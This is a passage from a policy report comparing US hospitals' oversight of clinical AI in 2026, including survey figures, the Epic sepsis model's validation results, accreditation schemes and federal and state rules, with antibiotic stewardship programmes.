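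CDC could still learn which parts of a programme matter, because most hospitals now send it antibiotic data and report each year how they run stewardship. It could check whether hospitals that start paying a physician and a pharmacist, or giving doctors feedback, then reduce their broad-spectrum use more than similar hospitals that do not. If so, regulators would have a reason to require those measures specifically.

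## How US hospitals oversee clinical AI in 2026

No federal agency collects data on clinical AI comparable to CDC's data on antibiotic stewardship. The best national figures come from the American Hospital Association's annual technology survey, which is voluntary and partly funded by the federal health technology office. A hospital's chief information officer usually fills it in, and nobody checks the answers.

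### How many hospitals use AI

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals in 2025. Of these hospitals, 81% used some kind of AI. Predictive AI, which estimates a patient's risk or sorts patients into groups, was used by 69%, and generative AI, which writes new text such as a draft note, by 77%.

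The most common uses were drafting notes from recorded conversations with patients (73%) and predicting inpatients' risks (70%), a category that includes sepsis scores. Just over half of hospitals used AI to help read medical images, and 41% used it to recommend treatments.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 32% of hospitals had used generative AI in 2024, counting only tools built into the electronic health record. By the same definition, the 2025 figure is 61%. Use therefore roughly doubled in a year, which is unusually fast for hospital technology.

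Small hospitals have kept up better with generative AI than with predictive AI. After adjustment for other characteristics, critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI, but their use of generative AI did not clearly differ. A note-drafting system can work without the detailed, structured patient data that a risk score needs, so a small hospital can buy the system from a vendor and start using it quickly.

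### How many hospitals test it

Paige Nong and colleagues reported in Health Affairs in January 2025 that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own health system's data and 44% had tested them for bias, according to Healthcare Dive. A biased model might, for example, raise more false alarms for patients of one race than another. McDill (2025) points out in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* that some of the models were administrative, so the figures cover billing and scheduling software as well as clinical AI.

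Testing was more common at hospitals that had built their own models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. It should be more common at hospitals that buy their models, because a hospital knows least about a model it didn't build.

Those answers came from 2023, and testing was more common in the next survey. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals using predictive AI had tested most or all of their models for accuracy in 2024, up from 63% in 2023. The share that had tested most or all of their models for bias rose from 44% to 57%.

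| Hospitals in 2024 | Use predictive AI | Of these, tested most or all models for accuracy | Tested most or all for bias | Monitor most or all after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Members of a hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Large (400 beds or more) | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Small (under 100 beds) | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
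| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |

Belonging to a hospital system made much more difference than size. A small hospital in a system can rely on a central team of data specialists, whereas an independent hospital has to find its own. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of system members that tested their AI for accuracy rose from 66% to 76%, while the share of independent hospitals that did so fell from 44% to 41%. The fall could be due to chance, but the gap between the two groups grew from 22 to 35 percentage points.

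The figures for hospitals in health systems probably overstate how much testing takes place locally. The survey asked whether hospitals had evaluated models using data from "your hospital or health system". A 60-bed hospital could truthfully answer yes if its parent company had tested the model at a much larger hospital in another city.

Very few hospitals said that they did no testing. For accuracy, 82% had tested at least a few models. At another 15%, the person who was supposed to know most about the hospital's technology did not know whether anyone had tested them, which leaves only about 3% that reported no testing.

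In the survey, three-quarters of hospitals said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this to banks, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a financial model. The banks' arrangement works because each group has a separate job, but the survey did not ask whether hospitals had divided the work in the same way. For stewardship programmes, by contrast, CDC's Core Elements called for a single leader responsible for the programme's results.

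Everson and colleagues found that a third of hospitals with predictive AI neither tested most of their models for accuracy or bias nor monitored most of them after launch. Of these hospitals, 28% had already started using generative AI. The survey's questions about testing covered only predictive models, so there are no equivalent national figures for note-drafting systems, now the most common AI tool in hospitals.

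A small survey from August 2026 suggests that even hospitals that test AI may lack good facilities for it. Researchers asked leaders at 27 health systems and found that 92% tested AI before using it, but only 44% had a dedicated platform or copy of their data for testing. Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, adds that 17 respondents complained of relying on manual spreadsheets. With so few respondents, the percentages are only a rough guide.

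Nong and colleagues suggested that hospitals skip testing for reasons including cost, a lack of technical skill and a belief that nobody requires it, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. That belief is largely correct for accuracy testing.

### What happened with the Epic sepsis model

Epic sells the most widely used hospital health-record system in the US. In 2018 it released the sepsis model that spread to hundreds of hospitals. Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) between 0.76 and 0.83 for the model. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

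In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. Its AUROC was 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at the alert threshold Wong's team studied, the model caught 33% of the patients with sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of the stays. For every 1,000 patients, the model would therefore have flagged about 180, including 22 with sepsis, and missed another 44 with sepsis.

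Part of the problem may have been that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics for suspected sepsis does not need software to raise the suspicion, but a high score at that point would still count in the model's favour. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the likely causes. It also mentions that earlier evaluations had not judged the model against clinical definitions of sepsis, and that the model did not transfer well between hospitals.

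Other hospitals had similar results. Patel and colleagues combined three studies of the original model, covering 11 sites, and calculated an average AUROC of 0.65. In one of those studies, values at nine hospitals ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. A hospital system that tested the model only at its best site would not have known how badly it worked at the worst. Some tests of Epic's model had better results, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives the published range as 0.47 to 0.83.

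False alarms waste nurses' time, and Patel and colleagues warn that they can also lead to unnecessary tests and antibiotics. Medicare's SEP-1 measure rewards fast treatment, so a doctor who receives a sepsis alert already has a reason to treat before confirming the diagnosis. A poor sepsis model can therefore create more work for the hospital's stewardship team.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. Hospitals train this version on data from their own past patients, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four large health systems.

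| Version 2 at four health systems | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version is much better, and it beat the original at all four systems, where the original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what the independent researchers found, unlike its figures for the first version.

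The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. Michigan would have missed more patients with sepsis at Emory's setting, and Emory's staff would have faced more false alarms at Michigan's. Epic could not have worked out the right threshold for either hospital without that hospital's data.

The last row of the table is a reason to read the AUROC with some caution. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if there was no blood count yet, because early scores were too erratic. They therefore left out the 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan that met the definition of sepsis within that hour, so the results describe how well the model works only for the remaining patients.

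In August 2025, Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the new version. Epic had released this better version the year after the independent Michigan study showed that the original performed poorly, although the company may already have been working on it. Four years after the study, more than 100 organisations were still using the original, and no regulator required them to switch.

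### What a local test involves

A hospital can test a sepsis model by running it silently, recording its scores without alerting anyone. After some months, staff use laboratory results, cultures and antibiotic records to identify the patients who had sepsis, and compare those cases with the model's scores. They then choose a threshold for alerts and decide how often an alert may repeat. The limit on repeats matters because Epic's model recalculates every patient's score every 15 minutes. Wong, Currey and colleagues simulated a rule that silenced further alerts for eight hours after the first.

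A large hospital can run this kind of test with a few good analysts, but a small one may not have enough patients. Suppose a rural hospital sees 1,000 patients a year and 22 of them develop sepsis, which matches the 2.2% rate at MetroHealth. If the model caught 13 of those cases, or 59%, its true detection rate could plausibly be anything from about 40% to nearly 80%. Even after careful testing, the hospital would not know whether the model was good enough. It would need several years of data, or similar hospitals willing to pool theirs. If it waited several years, the vendor might well have replaced the model by then.

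### The Joint Commission's guidance and certificate

In June 2025 The Joint Commission (2025) announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit organisation founded by clinicians. The partners planned to issue guidance on overseeing clinical AI first and offer a certificate later. CHAI's 3,000 members include hospitals, patient groups and technology companies, so some firms that sell clinical AI belong to a body that helps write the guidance.

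They published the guidance on 17 September 2025, according to ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*. It is not binding. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, summarise its seven elements:

1. Policy and governance: the hospital has rules for using AI and a structure that keeps its governing body informed.
2. Privacy and transparency: it tells patients when AI directly affects their care.
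3. Data security: it protects patient data and limits what vendors may do with any they receive.
4. Quality monitoring: it checks how tools perform before and after it starts using them.
5. Safety reporting: it voluntarily reports AI-related safety events, with identifying details removed, to an independent organisation.
6. Risk and bias assessment: it looks for risks and biases that could harm patients or limit their access to care.
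7. Education: it trains the staff who use the tools.

The fourth element comes closest to requiring local validation. Before buying a tool, the hospital should find out how the vendor tested it and whether the vendor will tune or validate it on patients like the hospital's own. After launch, the hospital should monitor the tool more closely the more directly it affects decisions about patients, so a sepsis alert would need more attention than software that predicts missed appointments. The guidance lets each hospital decide how much testing is enough, which is sensible given the range of tools but gives inspectors little to enforce.

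The certificate followed in early June 2026, under the name Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH). Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* lists its five areas:

- governance
- effective data management
- reduction of risk and bias
- monitoring, evaluation and validation of safety, effectiveness and responsible use
- transparency, education and training

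Most of the guidance fits easily under these headings, except the reporting of safety events. None of the five mentions it, although the Joint Commission could ask about it under monitoring. Without shared reports, a hospital that discovers a dangerous fault in a tool may fix it locally while hundreds of others keep using the same product.

CHAI had published playbooks a few days earlier to help hospitals meet the standards. Any healthcare organisation can apply, whether or not the Joint Commission accredits it. In *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026), Joint Commission leaders said they had designed the programme for small rural clinics as well as major health systems.

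The certificate is voluntary, and it covers the organisation rather than any product. A hospital could therefore earn it while using a weak sepsis model, as long as it had a convincing process for finding and correcting such problems. A hospital does not lose its accreditation or Medicare payments for not applying. This is the main difference from the Joint Commission's stewardship standard, which accredited hospitals had to meet from 2017.

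The first award went to Hackensack Meridian Health, New Jersey's largest health network, in the summer of 2026. According to the network, the Joint Commission examined its governance, privacy safeguards, staff training, information for patients, and processes for reducing bias and monitoring tools. The announcement includes no error rates for any of the tools, so patients can't learn from it what the network's checks found.

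*Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the organisation had been refining its AI governance for years, according to its medical informatics chief. Voluntary certificates tend to attract applicants who already do most of what the certificate requires. An independent hospital that tests none of its AI models has little reason to pay for an inspection that would show this.

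The Joint Commission could later move some of these requirements into its accreditation manual. But it recently cut that manual by nearly half under Accreditation 360, so it seems unlikely to add a long chapter on AI soon.

### URAC and the American Medical Association

URAC, another private accreditor, has its own programme for healthcare AI. Gaikwad (2026), writing in *Under the Microscope* in August, described going through what the article's title calls "Health Care's First AI Accreditation". The Joint Commission had promoted its own certificate as the first of its kind two months earlier. Competition may keep prices down, but it also lets a hospital choose the easier inspection. Medicare has not set a minimum standard for AI programmes, though it has set one for hospital accreditation.

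In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, published a framework for AI agents that take on clinical work. A doctor can ignore a risk score or correct a draft note, but an agent acts by itself, so its mistake may harm a patient before anyone can intervene. The AMA holds that agents should perform clinical functions only if evidence supports them and they keep performing well (Vaidya, 2026, *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*). The framework's four questions concern which tasks an agent may do, in what situations, and who is accountable for its actions. The AMA cannot require hospitals to ask these questions.

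### Federal rules on devices and software

FDA's rules apply mainly to manufacturers. In its 2022 guidance, the agency interpreted the Cures Act's exemption for decision-support software narrowly and cited software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as an example of a device. FDA loosened this guidance in January 2026. Among other changes, it said it would not enforce device rules against some software that gives a doctor a single recommendation when only one option is medically appropriate.

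Generative AI fits this framework poorly because a model that can write almost anything has no fixed list of outputs to test. FDA had not settled on an approach by autumn 2026. On 19 October, the American Hospital Association sent the agency recommendations on "potential regulatory frameworks" for devices that use generative AI, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026).

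Device law requires hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused or contributed to. This duty covers AI that counts as a device, but hospitals will report an event only if someone suspects the software. When a sepsis model fails to raise an alert, the patient's record shows a late diagnosis, and staff may never think to check the model's score.

In 2024, the federal health technology office published a separate rule requiring developers of certified health-record software to give users information about the predictive tools they supply. This includes what data the developer used to train a tool, how it performed in external tests and how often the developer updates it. Developers had to comply from January 2025. A hospital considering Epic's sepsis model could then look up these details instead of relying on a sales presentation.

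President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI that same month, but this did not repeal the rule, because an agency must follow a formal process to withdraw a regulation. The office began that process in December 2025, when it proposed to remove these requirements as part of a wider cut to its certification rules. It had not finalised changes to those rules by 4 August 2026.

Even if the transparency rule survives, it has large gaps. It does not require hospitals to read the information or act on it. It also covers only tools supplied by the developer of the hospital's health-record system. Richwine and colleagues found that 85% of the hospitals that used generative AI in 2025 had at least one tool from an outside company.

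### The non-discrimination rule

The federal rule that comes closest to requiring hospitals to oversee clinical AI is about discrimination. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, as nearly every hospital does. Regulations issued in 2024 applied the ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers both AI and paper flowcharts. Hospitals had until 1 May 2025 to comply.

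The rule requires a hospital to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. The hospital must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk that using each tool leads to discrimination. The second version of Epic's sepsis model uses the patient's age, so a hospital with that model should have identified it and considered whether using it is fair to older and younger patients.

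To do this properly, a hospital needs an inventory of its tools and someone to review them, which are two basic parts of an AI governance programme. But the rule does not require the hospital to test whether a tool is accurate. A model that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in every group of patients would not obviously violate it. What counts as "reasonable efforts" also depends partly on a hospital's size and resources, so small hospitals can do less.

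The Department of Health and Human Services enforces the rule, largely by investigating complaints, and can ultimately cut off federal funds. Complaints are a poor way to find biased software because patients rarely know that a model scored them and cannot see how it scored anyone else. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulations that concerned gender identity. Its reasoning did not cover the duty to examine decision tools for bias by race, age or disability.

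### State laws and the federal attempt to override them

State laws on clinical AI have mostly dealt with telling patients about it. Since January 2025, California has required hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to add a disclaimer when they use generative AI to write to patients about their health. The message must also explain how to reach a human. These requirements do not apply if a licensed clinician reads and reviews the message first.

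The exemption matters because 42% of hospitals nationally use AI to draft messages to patients, and a doctor who checks each draft before sending it does not have to mention the software. The law has more effect on chatbots that answer patients directly, which about a third of hospitals use. It encourages clinicians to review messages but provides no way to verify that they read them carefully.

Texas goes a little further. A law in force since September 2025 lets practitioners use AI in diagnosis if they review the records it produces and tell patients they are using it. A second law, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose more generally when AI is used in a patient's care, with extra time in emergencies. Neither the California law nor the two Texas laws require a hospital to set up an AI governance programme or to test a tool on its own patients. States have therefore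 not yet set a requirement for clinical AI like California's 2014 requirement that hospitals have a stewardship committee and a trained expert.

Federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill would have banned states from enforcing their AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department team to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so hospitals in California and Texas still have to follow their states' AI laws unless Congress or a court overrides them. The order may have more effect on legislators who are considering new laws, since they have a reason to wait if they expect a lawsuit.

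### Medicare has no AI condition

CMS does not appear to have proposed any condition of participation on AI. HHS, its parent department, has been more interested in getting hospitals to use AI. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Response to HHS RFI on AI in Health Care* (2026), dated 23 February, answered the department's request for information on "Accelerating the Adoption and Use of Artificial Intelligence as Part of Clinical Care". When the AMA published its framework in October, Vaidya said industry groups were issuing guidance on AI agents in the absence of federal regulation.

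Medicare's general conditions still apply to care that involves AI. A hospital must run a quality programme that tracks patient harm and addresses its causes, and its governing body is responsible for how the hospital operates. If a sepsis model repeatedly failed and patients died, a surveyor could cite the hospital for not investigating. But the surveyor would have no specific rule under which to ask, before anyone was hurt, whether the hospital had ever tested the model.

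## How far clinical AI resembles antibiotics

Eaneff, Obermeyer and Butte called on health systems to set up "algorithmic stewardship" programmes, which would oversee clinical AI much as antibiotic stewardship committees oversee antibiotics (*The Case for Algorithmic Stewardship for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies*, JAMA, October 2020). The programmes would have to ensure that hospitals used AI safely, effectively and fairly, and that it benefited diverse groups of patients.

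Eaneff and colleagues defined algorithms broadly, including both complex machine-learning models and simple rules, such as one that flags every patient with a fever and a fast pulse. This makes sense because a crude rule can produce as many false alarms as a sophisticated model. The federal non-discrimination rule of 2024 was similarly broad, covering paper flowcharts as well as AI.

Safety and effectiveness have close counterparts in antibiotic stewardship, but fairness does not. None of CDC's Core Elements addresses whether a programme serves different groups of patients equally well. Hospitals also seem to have been slow to adopt this part of the proposal. *Equity and AI Governance at Academic Medical Centers* (2024), an interview study, found that these centres engaged with equity only to a limited extent while developing their AI oversight.

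When the proposal appeared, Medicare's stewardship condition had been in force for little more than six months, so nobody yet knew what compulsory antibiotic programmes would achieve. Li and Wang responded in February 2021 with a letter to JAMA, *Algorithmic Stewardship in Health Care*, and Eaneff and colleagues replied.

### What later writers did with the idea

More papers on clinical AI use the word "stewardship" than compare AI with antibiotics. In *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) call for "clinical stewardship" of language models, meaning local validation, continued monitoring and stricter evidence requirements for riskier uses. In *From Data Stewardship to Model Stewardship*, Rozenblit, Labkoff and Safran propose extending the governance of health data to AI models. A hospital could follow either approach without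 giving anyone an antibiotic team's powers, such as holding an order until a pharmacist approves it.

*Algor-ethics*, an article on AI in critical care, adopts the 2020 term "algorithmic stewardship". It proposes that stewardship cover a system's whole life, including its training, and be adapted to each institution's data, technology and digital culture. Local adaptation follows the antibiotic model closely. But a hospital that buys a finished product cannot oversee its training, just as a stewardship pharmacist cannot oversee how a drug is manufactured.

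Surgeons have taken the comparison furthest, though they draw on hospital pharmacy as a whole rather than antibiotic stewardship alone. In *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper for a US society of gastrointestinal surgeons, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) recommend an "AI formulary", by analogy with the list of drugs that a hospital's clinicians may use. A chief health AI officer would vet new models, monitor those in use and phase out any that performed badly. Other staff would check how clinicians used the tools with patients, as clinical pharmacists do with drugs.

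Marwaha had already proposed a new job, the "algorithmic consultant", to do much of this work. A doctor with a difficult case could ask the consultant which model suited the patient, according to CTeL's *The AI Revolution in Medicine Needs a Translator*. Antibiotic stewardship programmes could rely on the list and the pharmacist because hospitals had both long before 1997, but most hospitals would have to create the equivalents for AI.

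### What the two have in common

National decisions about antibiotics and AI products leave clinicians to decide how to use them. Hashimoto and colleagues imagine a clinician who uses a tool trained on patients with Crohn's disease to assess someone with ulcerative colitis, a related but distinct condition. The result may be wrong even if the tool works well for Crohn's disease. A doctor can make the same kind of mistake with an antibiotic, and in either case the hospital is best placed to catch it.

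Unlike an antibiotic, a program can check the diagnosis in a patient's record and stay switched off for patients it isn't meant for. Hashimoto and colleagues want developers to be required to build in such limits. Vendors could then take on part of the job of preventing misuse, which with antibiotics falls almost entirely on hospitals.

Performance also varies by hospital. Ceftriaxone may cure most urinary infections at one hospital and fail more often at another where resistance is common. Hospital laboratories therefore publish a table, usually every year, of which drugs still work against local bacteria. Epic's sepsis model likewise needed very different alert thresholds at Michigan and Emory. In both cases the manufacturer cannot tell how its product will perform at a hospital without local data, which is probably the best reason for a hospital programme.

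Individual clinicians can rarely see the harm. Suppose a sepsis model misses 30% of cases in one group of patients and 40% in another. A doctor who treats ten sepsis patients from each group would on average see three misses in the first and four in the second, and would have no reason to suspect a pattern.

In 2019, the year before the proposal, Obermeyer and his colleagues reported a real case of this in Science. They examined software that health systems used to choose patients for extra help with chronic illness. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs and used them as a measure of need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so the software gave Black patients lower scores than their illness warranted. The researchers needed the records of nearly 50,000 people to show this bias.

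The developer had chosen to predict costs, so a hospital could detect the problem but would have struggled to fix it alone. *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* likewise traces bias partly to developers' conscious decisions. A hospital's bias test is useful only if someone then changes the product or stops using it.

Both kinds of oversight need several professions, though AI needs a wider range. A physician and a pharmacist can together judge nearly every antibiotic order in a hospital, but they would be poorly placed to judge a tool that reads head scans. Duke University's health system had an oversight committee and three specialist subcommittees following 52 algorithms when Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight* appeared. Reviewing each algorithm just once a year would mean one review a week.

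Few hospitals could copy Duke's approach, and some may not need to. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes how a large health system expanded its oversight as it acquired more tools. The health system's team thought it probably could not have justified its present committee if several AI tools had not already needed oversight. A single hospital can start with a general committee, as a veterans' hospital in Tampa did, according to *Establishing a Hospital Artificial Intelligence Committee to Improve Patient Care* (2022). A small hospital might manage with one responsible person who knows whom to call about each tool.

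### Resistance spreads between patients, and software faults spread between customers

*Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward* (2026) describes antibiotic stewardship as weighing a definite benefit for one patient against "a diffuse and delayed cost to everyone treated later". In the study, researchers trained an AI agent to make treatment decisions on a simulated ward. They had to include resistance in its reward, alongside treatment success, costs and side effects, to make it take account of later patients.

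One of the strongest arguments for compulsory antibiotic stewardship is that a prescription can harm people who had no part in the decision. This argument does not apply to a sepsis score. If a hospital uses one badly, its own patients suffer, but the model does not become less accurate at other hospitals. There is still a case for regulation, because many Medicare conditions exist to protect a hospital's own patients. A patient usually cannot tell that a model has scored them, let alone judge whether the hospital tested it.

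Software faults spread through the vendor rather than from patient to patient. The first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotic orders as a predictor at every hospital that ran it, so any weakness this caused would have reached hundreds of hospitals at once. A hospital can at least isolate patients who carry resistant bacteria. The remedy for a software fault is for the vendor to correct the model and warn all its customers, and for FDA to require this where the software is a medical device.

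A shared product also makes one hospital's test valuable to others. Michigan's published study of the Epic model gave hundreds of hospitals information about software they were using, but Michigan paid for it. Hospitals will tend to test too little if each counts only the benefit to itself, and few will publish an embarrassing result voluntarily. This effect on third parties could still justify a rule, though a rule about sharing results would address it better than one requiring every hospital to work alone.

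Sharing test results would help small hospitals most. A rural hospital with 22 sepsis cases a year learns little from testing a model alone. Fifty such hospitals would together have 1,100 cases a year, enough to measure the model's average detection rate across them to within about three percentage points. They would still need to check that no single hospital was far below the average.

Within a hospital, every new alert makes the existing ones less effective, which somewhat resembles antibiotic resistance. Suppose three departments each install a tool that interrupts a nurse five times a shift. Each vendor could show that its own product raised a tolerable number of alarms, but the nurse would face fifteen and might start to ignore them all. Because only the hospital can see the total, this problem strengthens the case for a hospital programme, and would do so even if every product were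 accurate.

### A drug stays the same, but a model can change

The most direct objection to comparing AI with drugs is that an AI system can change while it is in use. Meropenem is still the molecule that the FDA approved in 1996, but a note-drafting system may behave differently from one month to the next because the vendor has replaced its language model.

The objection is stronger against drugs in general than against antibiotics. Unlike blood-pressure tablets, antibiotics become less useful as other people take them, because bacteria evolve resistance. Hospitals already deal with this by updating their tables of local resistance and changing their guidelines.

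A model can lose accuracy in a similar way when a hospital's patients or practices change. For this reason, *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (Bürger, Besouw and colleagues, 2026) treats surveillance after launch as a stage in the life of an AI medical device. If a hospital opens a cancer unit, for example, a model that treats a high white cell count as a sign of infection may miss sepsis in the new patients, because chemotherapy often lowers the count. This can happen even if nobody has altered the software and the hospital's earlier test was sound at the time. The programme therefore has to repeat its tests, but hospitals are familiar with this kind of work, and having to repeat it is no reason to doubt that they should do it.

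Updates depart further from the antibiotic model because the hospital may not know about them. Patil and colleagues note that vendors of commercial language models sometimes do not disclose the precise version. They advise researchers to record the dates they used a model and, where possible, to keep samples of its output. A hospital could adapt this by keeping 100 recorded visits, with patients' permission, and running them through its note-drafting system every month. A sudden rise in invented symptoms would reveal an unannounced change.

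Vendors already know when they change a tool, and telling hospitals before each significant change would take far less work than having hospitals detect it themselves, so this duty belongs mainly with vendors. *A Clinical-Operational Framework for Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use in Infection Risk Management* suggests how hospitals could use the information. They would keep an inventory of each tool's validation status, monitoring plan and criteria for suspending it, and staff would record the model version when it changed.

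A manufacturer of software that FDA regulates as a device can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which sets out the changes it expects to make and how it will retrain and update the model. If FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. Vendors can therefore improve their products quickly, but a hospital may still need to reset its alert threshold after an update. These plans do not cover software outside FDA's authority, including most note-drafting systems.

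### Drugs come through the pharmacy, but AI can bypass it

A hospital's pharmacy and therapeutics committee decides, or advises those who decide, what goes on the formulary, which defines the drugs clinicians can use (Cleveland Clinic, *Keys to Developing a System-Wide Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee*). At UCSF Health in San Francisco, the committee is part of the medical staff's governance and includes physicians, pharmacists, nurses and other staff (its duties are set out in UCSF Health's *Pharmacy & Therapeutics Committee Charter*). Preauthorisation works because the pharmacy, not the doctor, has the drug.

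AI has no such single point of entry. Patil and colleagues describe tools that Epic has built into its health-record system to draft notes and patient messages and to help plan hospital stays. A hospital can often leave these tools switched off, but only if someone notices them. Hashimoto and colleagues add that separate departments may buy their own tools, so that nobody knows everything the organisation is using.

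Hospitals have no control over some uses of AI. A doctor can describe a case to a general-purpose chatbot on a personal phone, but would find it much harder to bring in an antibiotic such as meropenem from outside the hospital. Patients also ask chatbots about their symptoms before they arrive, and Patil and colleagues point out that this happens outside any system the institution governs.

A programme that relied on approving tools in advance would therefore miss many of them. This weakens the case for using preauthorisation as a model for AI more than the case for having a programme. The programme would first have to find out what software is in use, a step antibiotic teams could skip because the pharmacy already had the list. The hospital can then control purchasing contracts, access to patient records and the settings of its record system. An AI formulary would work reasonably well for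 a sepsis model, which needs live data from the record, but badly for a chatbot that needs only a browser.

Record-system vendors would have to help, because they know which functions contain AI. They could give hospitals a current list and keep new functions off until the hospital turns them on. Without that list, a two-person team might spend most of its time searching menus for AI functions.

### Antibiotics have a unit of use, and AI has none

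CDC can compare wards because a day of therapy means roughly the same thing everywhere. Clinical AI has no equivalent unit. Epic's sepsis model produces 96 scores a day for each patient. In the same time, an image reader might produce one result and a note-drafting system a two-page document, so a regulator would learn nothing from adding these outputs together.

This makes a national ratio like the SAAR impossible for AI as a whole. A hospital can still judge individual tools, and some are easier to judge than antibiotic use, because a day of therapy does not show whether the patient needed the drug. A radiologist reads the scan after the software does, so the hospital can count how many bleeds the software missed. For a note-drafting system, staff could compare 50 drafts with recordings of the visits and count the invented or missing facts.

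Antibiotic researchers are still working on that problem. University of Iowa Internal Medicine described a framework that scores three prescribing decisions separately. A federal agency that wanted comparable AI data would have to go further and choose a measure for each type of tool. It could begin with hospitals that use the same product, such as the hundreds that have Epic's second sepsis model.

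Hospitals also need to know more than whether a model is accurate. Patil and colleagues cite evidence that a clinician working with a model can do worse than the model alone. Even a sepsis alert that is always right might save nobody if nurses routinely close it without reading it. An AI oversight programme would have to measure what staff did after the alert, much as antibiotic teams count how often doctors accept their advice.

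### Oversight can also keep a good tool out

Antibiotic stewardship has always aimed to improve prescribing as well as reduce it, as the title of *Better, not just fewer* reflects. A team that delayed treatment for sepsis would do serious harm, but a patient loses nothing when a pharmacist persuades a doctor to stop an unnecessary antibiotic. By contrast, a committee that delays an effective AI tool can leave patients worse off and never learn which patients were affected.

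In 2025 Cleveland Clinic expanded its use of Bayesian Health's sepsis system after extensive local testing. The system found 46% more cases than older tools and cut false alerts tenfold, according to *Clinical Domain*, a textbook chapter on medical AI. On those figures, if a hospital's old tool found 100 cases a year, delaying the new system by a year would leave about 46 more unflagged. Doctors would recognise many of those patients anyway, and the comparison was not a randomised trial, so the harm from waiting would be smaller than that, but it is unlikely to be zero.

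Few models get as far as Cleveland's did. *The deployment has already happened*, an article in the newsletter iccn, reports an estimate that fewer than 2% of published AI algorithms for intensive care reach the bedside, with governance and infrastructure as the main obstacles. The figure is weak evidence that hospitals are blocking useful tools, since researchers publish many models that nobody should use on patients. But it does suggest a new approval process could add to an existing bottleneck.

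The risk of delay changes how a programme should work. Patil and colleagues would treat draft notes and patient leaflets as lower-risk uses, provided that a clinician reviews them. For tools that diagnose, triage or recommend treatment, they want a silent test in the hospital before anyone sees the output, as well as stronger studies. A hospital could approve the lower-risk uses quickly and check samples afterwards, which is closer to audit and feedback than to preauthorisation. It would keep advance approval for software that could hurt someone before anyone could intervene.

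Rules that ignored this distinction would be hardest on small hospitals. Hashimoto and colleagues think many hospitals lack the money and technical skill to build their own oversight. If the law required a committee at such a hospital to approve every tool, the committee might approve everything because its members could not judge the tools, or refuse everything because that felt safer.

### Infectious disease is a specialty, and AI oversight is not yet one

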